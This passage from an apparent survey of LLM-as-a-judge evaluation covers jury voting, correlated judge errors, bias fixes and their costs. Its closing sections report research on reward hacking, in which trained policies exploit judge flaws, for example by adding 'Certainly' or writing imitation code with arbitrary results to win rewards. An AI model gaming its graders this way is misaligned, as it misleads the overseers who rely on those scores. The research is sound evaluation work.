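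Padded answers alone cannot reveal overcorrection, because a judge that dislikes all long answers will also reject padding. Soumik therefore used two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer, from 64 to 178 words on average, without adding facts. In another 25, he cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version really was more complete. Together, the two kinds of pairs separate three types of judge:

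| The judge | Original or padded answer | Full or shortened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Favours length | Padded | Full |
| Responds to content | Original or tie | Full |
| Penalises length | Original | Shortened |

Without any instruction about length, all five of Soumik's judges passed the second test, choosing the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. An evaluator could test a judge on both kinds of pairs before and after adding a warning. If the judge stops choosing padded answers but starts choosing shortened ones, the warning is too strong.

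The second test would probably miss a mild overcorrection, because cutting more than half of an answer makes the test easy. Pairs that differ by one useful sentence would be more sensitive, like those in which Zhao and colleagues left out one step. But the plain answer was better in all of their pairs, so a judge that had started to penalise citations would have scored perfectly. An evaluator also needs pairs in which the answer with citations is somewhat better because its sources add information.

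## Juries of different models

A jury asks several different models the same question and combines their verdicts by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Repeated votes by one judge all share its biases, but different models may have different biases. If one judge favours long answers and another favours short ones, their errors can partly cancel. A jury therefore helps less when its members often make the same mistakes.

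### The Condorcet argument

The case for juries comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. For voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer, it needs two premises:

1. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter's mistake more likely.

If both premises hold, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a jury of three is right 90% of the time and a jury of nine 98%.

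Neither premise necessarily holds for LLM judges. A judge that is usually right may still be wrong on most questions of one kind. On those questions, adding similar judges makes the wrong verdict more likely, as does repeating one judge's vote. If nine judges all fail on the same 20% of questions, the jury is right 80% of the time, no more often than any one judge.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

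*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea for LLM judges. Its jury had three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and the jury's verdict was the majority vote. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

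| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much at the prices of the time. But voting explains little of its lead. Each of the three members beat GPT-4 on the first two sets, and the jury's kappa was within 0.014 of its best member's on every set. GPT-4's prompt also explains some of the gap, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

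Voting may have helped more in a second test, where the judges ranked models by their answers to difficult chatbot prompts. The jury's ranking correlated at 0.917 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.883 for each of its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

### How many votes a jury is worth

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation φ. Averaging k such judges leaves a variance of σ²[φ + (1 − φ)/k], the same formula as for repeated runs with shared noise. Averaging n independent judges would leave σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

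n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

To measure φ, an evaluator records a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records is their φ, and the formula uses the average over all pairs of judges. A jury of k judges is worth k votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On 1,000 items from the dataset MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

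9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on answer pairs from RewardBench. The last column gives an estimate of how accurate the jury would have been if the same judges had made independent errors.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury | Best member | Jury if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
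| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury was clearly less accurate than its best member on three datasets and about equal to it on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a judge reported a contradiction where the annotators saw none, a bias that voting can't remove because all the judges share it.

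At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, and five judges already provide 1.96. Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two developers, and a jury with one judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 votes. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456.

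Some of this correlation may come from debatable labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so several judges could reasonably reject the annotators' majority choice on the same item. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

### More accurate judges share more errors

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges on RewardBench, using five open models with two prompts each. The ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, with an average correlation (φ) of 0.206. The researchers also tested newer and stronger judges, and compared several juries on the same 400 pairs of answers.

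| Jury | Judges | Average member's accuracy | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 5 | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open models | 11 | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges made few mistakes, but those mistakes were highly correlated, with a φ of 0.56. Adding open models made the jury's votes more independent but didn't make it more accurate than those three, because the formula measures the judges' independence and ignores their accuracy. The mixed jury was the most accurate only on the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, though Hossain and colleagues describe it as the most accurate they tested. On that dataset, its majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, while the three frontier judges averaged 71%.

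Shared errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare the models' answers to 100 questions, they cast 1,000 votes, but on only 100 questions. On one type of question, treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of simulated samples, compared with 52% when each question counted as a single observation.

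A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes as LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%. Part of the overlap may come from unstated grading conventions, because Jev and the LLM judges mostly gave lower grades than the human raters.

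### When the best judge is unknown

A jury can still be useful to an evaluator who has no human labels for identifying the best judge. Kohli identified the best member with the same human labels used to score it. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the jury was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

The best judge also changed between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI but scored 68.3% on MNLI, where the jury scored 72.0%. Using a jury therefore reduces the risk of relying on the wrong judge. Verga and colleagues' jury slightly beat its best member on two of the three question sets. This counts against Kohli's suggestion that they found a benefit because they compared the jury with its average member.

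A jury doesn't always improve accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 68.0% of the time, which was below the judges' average accuracy, though counting ties as errors may explain some of the gap. Weak or redundant members can also lower a jury's accuracy. In Kohli's MNLI test, dropping any one of six judges raised the jury's accuracy, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

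A small labelled sample may be enough to choose a single judge to use instead of a jury. Suppose two judges differ in accuracy by 6 points, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items. Testing both on 100 labelled items would identify the better judge about 91% of the time. If they differed by only 2 points, the test would identify the better judge about 67% of the time, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only 2 points.

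### Giving reliable judges more weight

An evaluator can also keep the whole jury and give some judges more influence. Kohli weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy on labelled items, which raised the jury's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent.

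Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed another method that needs no labels, called BT-sigma. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which, as in DIAL, the log-odds of i beating j are the difference between their scores, s_i − s_j. In BT-sigma, i and j are answers, and the log-odds for judge k are

(s_i − s_j) / σ_k

where σ_k shows how weakly the judge responds to a difference in scores. If answer i leads by 1 point, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 prefers it with probability 0.88, and a judge with a σ_k of 2 prefers it with probability 0.62.

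The method first averages each judge's probabilities over both answer orders. It then jointly fits the scores and the values of σ_k to all the judges' probabilities. When it adjusts the scores, it weights the mismatch between each judge's probabilities and the model's predictions by 1/σ_k. No set of scores can fit a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so judges with many cycles tend to receive a large σ_k and have less influence.

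Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models on news summaries with human ratings. The jury's average rank correlation with those ratings was 0.452 when the judges' probabilities were averaged, 0.494 with an unweighted Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 with BT-sigma. Gemma 2 9B alone reached 0.504 with the unweighted model, so BT-sigma made the jury about as good as its best member without using labels to identify that member. BT-sigma did slightly worse than the unweighted model on two of eight measures of summary and dialogue quality.

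The learned weights reflect consistency more than accuracy. On the summaries, 1/σ_k correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle and at 0.72 with its agreement with people. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. If most of the jury shares that preference, the common ranking will follow it, and the judges with the strongest preference may receive the most weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses a similar model, warns that its judge weights do not measure objective correctness.

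BT-sigma also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A version that uses only the winner of each comparison had lower correlations on all four measures for the summaries.

### Diversity and self-preference

Juries are better suited to reducing self-preference, because each judge favours a different family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues measured this preference in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment covers only the preference for other models in the same family.

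A judge's bias towards its own model family can be measured by comparing its scores for that family's answers with other judges' scores for the same answers. Comparing them with the judge's scores for other families confuses bias with quality. Counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497, almost exactly its average for all families, so it looked unbiased. But the other three judges gave the same answers an average of only 0.421, which is 7.6 percentage points lower. Yi's answers were weaker than average, and the Yi judge's higher scores hid this. Measured against the other judges' scores, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

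Familiarity may explain part of this preference. The judges predicted text from their own family better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

Averaging one judge from each of the four families reduces the advantage a family gets from its own judge to a quarter, or about 1 to 2 points. Because all four families get a similar advantage, most of it cancels when the evaluator compares them. A model from a family with no judge on the jury is at a slight disadvantage. If enough other judges are available, the evaluator can avoid this by leaving out any judge related to the models being compared.

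The choice of jury members can change many results. When one judge came from the same family as one of the two models being compared, the winner differed from the balanced jury's choice in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these differences come from favouritism, since any change of judges affects some close cases. Awuni and colleagues also used the balanced jury only as a basis for comparison and did not show that its verdicts were more accurate.

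A jury cannot remove a preference that all its members share. In this invented example, answers A and B are equally good, but A is longer. A comes from the first judge's model family and B from the second's. Positive numbers indicate a preference for A.

| Source of bias | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Jury average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own family | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

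The family preferences cancel, but the preference for length remains. Soumik's five judges, however, differed on length, so a jury of them could partly cancel that bias. They all preferred formatted answers, so no weighting of their votes could remove the style bias.

### Why unanimous verdicts can be wrong

Some evaluators accept an answer only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database code, as a cautious choice where accepting bad code would be harmful. Unanimous approval would be very strong evidence that an answer is good if the judges were independent. But in Kohli's MNLI test, the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Agreement still carried some information, since the jury was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

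Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, developed a way to test whether a jury's agreement is trustworthy. Their jury of three small open models decides whether factual claims are true without seeing any evidence. The method has three steps:

1. Give the jury a sample of claims known to be false, and record which ones each judge accepts.
2. Flag the jury as risky if the judges tend to accept the same false claims, and if all three accept a claim much more often than independent errors would predict.
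3. If the jury is flagged, have the same judges check every claim that the majority accepts against a trusted reference. Claims that the majority rejects stay rejected.

The votes alone don't show whether a unanimous verdict is correct, so the flag applies to the whole jury. In one test, Zhou and Lin changed numbers, such as dates or quantities, in true claims. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the altered claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

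The table compares several policies on 300 claims, half of them true and half containing an altered number. One judge checking one claim counts as one call.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the majority approves | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Accept only if all approve | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check claims on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
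| Check claims the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements let through 20.1% of the false claims, because all three judges had approved them. JuryProbe caught these claims, but it never checks rejected claims, so it accepted only 58.1% of the true claims. Checking every claim gave better results but took about twice as many calls. JuryProbe is most useful when references are expensive to obtain and accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

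The reduction to zero is a best case, because the references were correct and directly contradicted the altered numbers. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search program to find references for scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

In every case where the method flagged the jury, it gave the same results as a simpler policy that always checks accepted claims. The test in the first two steps only helps the evaluator decide when to skip those checks, and it doesn't guarantee that skipping them is safe. A jury can also become risky later if it receives different kinds of false claims. In one simulation, a jury that had passed the test accepted 42.9% of false claims after the errors in them changed to altered numbers, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test regularly with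 newly labelled claims.

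## The fixes compared: which bias, what gain, what cost

Most of the studies above tested one kind of fix, each with its own judges and data, so their gains are hard to compare. Soumik tried nine strategies on the same five judges, two from 2024 and three from 2025. His tables give results for five of the nine:

- The plain prompt asks for a verdict with reasons.
- The order swap judges each pair twice and applies the tie rule.
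- The rubric asks for scores on five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, alongside the verdict.
- Reasoning first asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- The combined prompt asks for both the analysis and the rubric scores, and runs in both orders under the tie rule.

The tables leave out juries, reference answers, repeated votes by one judge and larger combinations of fixes.

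Each cell in the table below gives two percentages of agreement with human labels. The first is for 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and the second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
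| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined prompt added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations. Most of the other gains could be noise, because 400 pairs are too few to detect differences smaller than about 4 to 5 points.

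Ties explain part of the pattern. Humans labelled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude declared a tie on only 3% or 4%. The order swap raised this to 13–21%, and some of the new ties presumably matched human ones. Claude already declared ties on 24% of pairs but had the lowest agreement, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. Having Claude reason before giving its verdict cut its ties to 4% and raised its agreement by 7.2 points.

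On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the order swap lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik writes that the loss was up to 13 points, but in his tables that figure is Llama's loss with the combined prompt. An evaluator who expects clear winners can avoid this loss by averaging scores over the two orders instead of declaring ties.

### A fix for one bias can strengthen another

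On Soumik's constructed pairs, style bias (0.10 to 0.76) was far larger than position bias (at most 0.04). Having the judge reason before giving its verdict lowered style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But with the combined prompt, which also includes reasoning, style bias was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude.

Both prompts increased most judges' preference for longer answers. The table shows the preference for a padded answer over the original, on a scale from −1 to 1.

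| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With only 50 pairs, a single verdict can cause a change of 0.02, but GPT-4o's shift is much larger. A judge that analyses each answer in detail may give more credit for extra material, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. With the combined prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement in the study, but its preference for length also rose. An evaluator who chooses a fix by agreement alone could therefore make a bias worse.

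### Newer judges

Soumik's style test compares only markdown with plain prose. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test, RM-Bench, which presents answers in three styles. GPT-6 Astra chose the better answer 91.8% of the time when both answers had the same style, and 90.1% when the worse one was more elaborate. Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text, was less accurate and its accuracy fell further, from 85.4% to 76.6%. The effect of style therefore seems small for at least one of the strongest judges, but not for a much cheaper one.

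The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges in their MT-Bench test, while Soumik measured up to 0.44. But Norman and colleagues used a different measure and a single rubric, and they warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared from other tasks. Both results could be right if judges give length little weight in ordinary comparisons but still respond to it when the answers are otherwise similar.

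Soumik's low figures for position bias come from pairs of identical answers, where a tie is an easy choice. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, judges gave the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. The preference for the first answer was stronger for relevance than for naturalness, and stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related answering model also showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points.

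Changing the judge often matters more than changing the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models grade 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 versions of the judge. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the prompt rarely changed it much. Detailed prompts lowered the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points, while reducing the amount of reasoning changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

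These accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label where at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

### Which fixes add up

Lail and Markham ran a newer comparison on RewardBench 2. They tried averaging eight scores and adding a one-sentence criterion for the type of question. For mathematics, the criterion was that the reasoning be valid and the final answer correct. They also tried showing the judge an answer it had already scored, and sending uncertain cases from a smaller judge to a larger one. Costs in the table are relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

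| Method with GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score with the criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores with the scored example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight scores with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| All four techniques | 82.6% | 6.8 |

The criterion added about 2 points even after sampling, probably because it changes what the judge looks for. The scored example added 1 to 2 points when the judge gave a single score, but almost nothing when eight scores were averaged. Lail and Markham argue that the example mainly steadies the judge's use of the scale, which averaging already does. Combining all the methods cost more than using the criterion with eight scores and was no more accurate.

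Their headline gain of 13.5 points compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with both useful fixes (85.8%) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with neither (72.3%), so the judge changes as well as the fixes. All the judges ran with built-in reasoning switched off, and reasoning might provide some of the same benefit as sampling.

A fix can also remove useful influences along with harmful ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) put a misleading appeal to authority in the system prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was acting as the judge. The appeal turned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones but also corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts. Adding guidance to verify claims, drawn from the judge's past runs, reduced these rates to 8% and 13%.

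Whether this raises accuracy depends on a, the judge's accuracy without the cue:

change in accuracy = 0.10a − 0.17(1 − a)

The guidance helps only if a is above about 63%. This threshold assumes the two rates stay the same for judges of different accuracy, which the experiment doesn't establish.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, compares juries and calibration on the same data. In its test, 14 judges checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it reduced the error to 2.8%, which suggests that the judges were too lenient. A regression fitted to human labels reached 1.2%, but those labels took about 200 hours of work. The four-vote rule takes much less work, though an evaluator still needs some labels to know that four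 is a suitable threshold.

### Counting calls

An order swap takes two calls, drawing N samples takes N, and a jury of k judges takes k. A rubric takes one call per criterion if the judge checks each separately. The counts multiply when an evaluator combines the fixes, so three judges, two orders and five samples require 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 calls for one comparison. Scoring an answer by itself needs no order swap, so it takes 15 calls per answer.

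The number of judge calls grows quickly in reinforcement learning. A run with 300 training steps, 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt produces 76,800 answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls per prompt, or 537,600 in total.

The table's fee estimates for such a run use two prices Li and colleagues measured: $0.39 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-4.1 mini and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. The last row uses the same price for all three judges.

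| Method | Calls | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 76,800 | $30 | $940 |
| Five scores per answer | 384,000 | $150 | $4,700 |
| All pairs, both orders | 537,600 | $210 | $6,500 |
| Ten criteria, checked separately | 768,000 | $300 | $9,400 |
| All pairs, both orders, three judges, five samples | 8,064,000 | $3,100 | $98,000 |

These estimates are rough. The judges returned only a verdict and probabilities, so written explanations or longer answers would cost more. Providers may charge less when several calls share a prompt. Comparing each answer with one fixed baseline answer, in both orders, would take 153,600 calls instead of 537,600, but the result would depend on the choice of baseline.

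### What a judgment costs

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost when the models differ in price. Soumik estimates that a comparison using the combined prompt costs about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, judging the 268,800 pairs in the training example would cost about $270 with Gemini or $4,000 with Claude. He lists Llama as free only because Google's service charged nothing for it at the time.

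In a more extreme example from *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of GPT-OSS-120B discussed 200 pieces of reasoning in 2,173 calls for $12.35, while Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same material in 200 calls for $79.13. The group also scored higher on a balanced measure of accuracy, 82.3 to 73.7. Since all three members were the same model, this is closer to repeated sampling with discussion than to a jury of different models.

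For rubrics, *AsymmetryZero* (2026) reports that having five judges check one criterion costs $0.064 with frontier models and $0.0019 with smaller ones. With 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench, grading one answer would cost about $0.70 with the frontier models or $0.02 with the smaller ones. The smaller models did not always reach the same verdicts as the frontier models.

Writing a reference answer can cost far more than judging with it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small decision model called Kev-4B judged 1,000 pairs using references written by GPT-5.6. This cost $4.47, almost all of it for the references, and Kev-4B was right 88.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 judged the same pairs directly for $6.76 and was right 93.4% of the time, so using Kev-4B with references cost about a third less but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The saving grows when several answers to a prompt share one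 reference, as in reinforcement learning.

An evaluator can also reserve the expensive judge for difficult cases. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, this method sent 31% to GPT-6 and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair, with accuracy 0.9 points higher. On two harder sets, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and cut the cost by only a quarter.

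Lail and Markham's version of this idea, which used the spread of repeated scores to find doubtful verdicts, worked less well. It reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had more spread than a randomly chosen right one only about 60% of the time. The corresponding figure for Jev's confidence was 73% to 88%, depending on the dataset. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that escalation depends on a good signal of when the first judge is wrong.

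### Biases and fixes side by side

The table summarizes the effects described so far. "No effect" for sampling, order swaps and expected scores follows from how those methods work. "Untested" means that the studies discussed here do not isolate the effect. A fix that reduces a bias may still lower accuracy, for example if a strict warning leads the judge to call small but real differences ties.

| Fix | Calls per judgment | Position | Verbosity | Style | Self-preference |
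|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with one prompt | N | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Order swap | 2 | Removes, if equally strong in both orders | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Expected score from token probabilities | 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Calibration on human labels | 1, plus labels | Reduces | Reduces | Untested separately | Reduces |
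| Human-written reference answer | 1, plus the reference | Untested | Untested | Untested | Reduces |
| Instance-specific rubric | 1, or one per criterion | Can worsen, if levels are graded | Untested separately | Untested separately | Untested |
| Reasoning first | 1 | Can worsen | Can worsen | Reduces | Untested |
| Warning about a named bias | 1 | Reduces or worsens, depending on the judge | No clear effect | Reduces for citations, no clear effect for formatting | Untested |
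| Self-review | 3 | Reduces or worsens, depending on the judge | Reduces | Reduces | Untested |
| Removing the cue | 1 or 2 | No effect | Reduces | Reduces, but can worsen for some judges | Untested |
| Jury of different models | k | Reduces, if the judges lean in different directions | Reduces, if the judges differ | No effect on a shared preference | Reduces |

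## How training on a judge's score finds its remaining errors

Every fix in the table leaves some bias. In an evaluation this may do little harm, because the models wrote their answers without regard to the judge. When the score is used as a reward, training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common, so the judge's average error can grow even though the judge hasn't changed.

This makes average accuracy a poor guide to how a judge will perform as a reward. Suppose a judge grades ordinary answers correctly 98% of the time but accepts 60% of worthless answers of one kind. Its overall accuracy is about 98% when the policy produces that kind once in 1,000 answers, but falls to 40% if training leads the policy to produce only that kind.

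### Why bias accumulates and noise mostly cancels

A judge's bias pushes the policy in the same direction at every update, while random errors partly cancel. Suppose the policy uses bullet points in 1% of its answers, and each of 200 training steps changes the log-odds of using them. A bias that adds 0.05 per step adds 10 in total, which raises the share to more than 99%. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step produce a total with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √200 = 0.71, which would typically leave the share between 0.5% and 2%. Real training is less regular, partly because a rare feature earns few rewards at first.

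Noise still weakens the training signal. Suppose a judge accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones, at random. Right answers earn an average reward of 1 − β and wrong ones earn α, so the difference is

J = 1 − α − β

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that random errors multiply the training signal by J once GRPO has subtracted the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies the signal by another factor. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the policy should still learn the right thing, but more slowly. If J is 0, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

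In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. This result may make wrong rewards look less harmful than they are. A related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same benchmark from entirely random rewards, perhaps because it had seen the problems before, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped.

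### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding both to an exact checker. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew each model's true accuracy.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejection of right answers also mostly delayed it, because the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese.

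The damage was greater when the checker accepted wrong answers systematically. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" and 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. In the first test, the policy could put "Certainly" in front of correct working, but in the second it learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result.

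Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage from its true correctness, then average over the answers that contain the pattern. Common patterns tended to make accuracy stall if their average was positive and made it collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative average usually died out.

A checker with fewer errors could train a worse policy. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value on either side, and accuracy stalled. The researchers then halved the range to cover only one side. This lowered the error rate before training but led to worse training, apparently because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

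### Exposure and the first exploited flaw

A real judge has many flaws, and a policy may never come across most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an evaluator can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 patterns of degenerate answers, which make no real attempt at a problem but which some judges accept. All the judges had a reference answer, but this does not reliably stop a judge from accepting degenerate answers.

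Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of rewarded answers per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Each step used 256 answers, 8 for each of 32 prompts. In one run, pattern A made up 1.40% of the starting policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Pattern B made up 1.87%, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time.

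Pattern A: 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 = 3.2

Pattern B: 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 = 1.4

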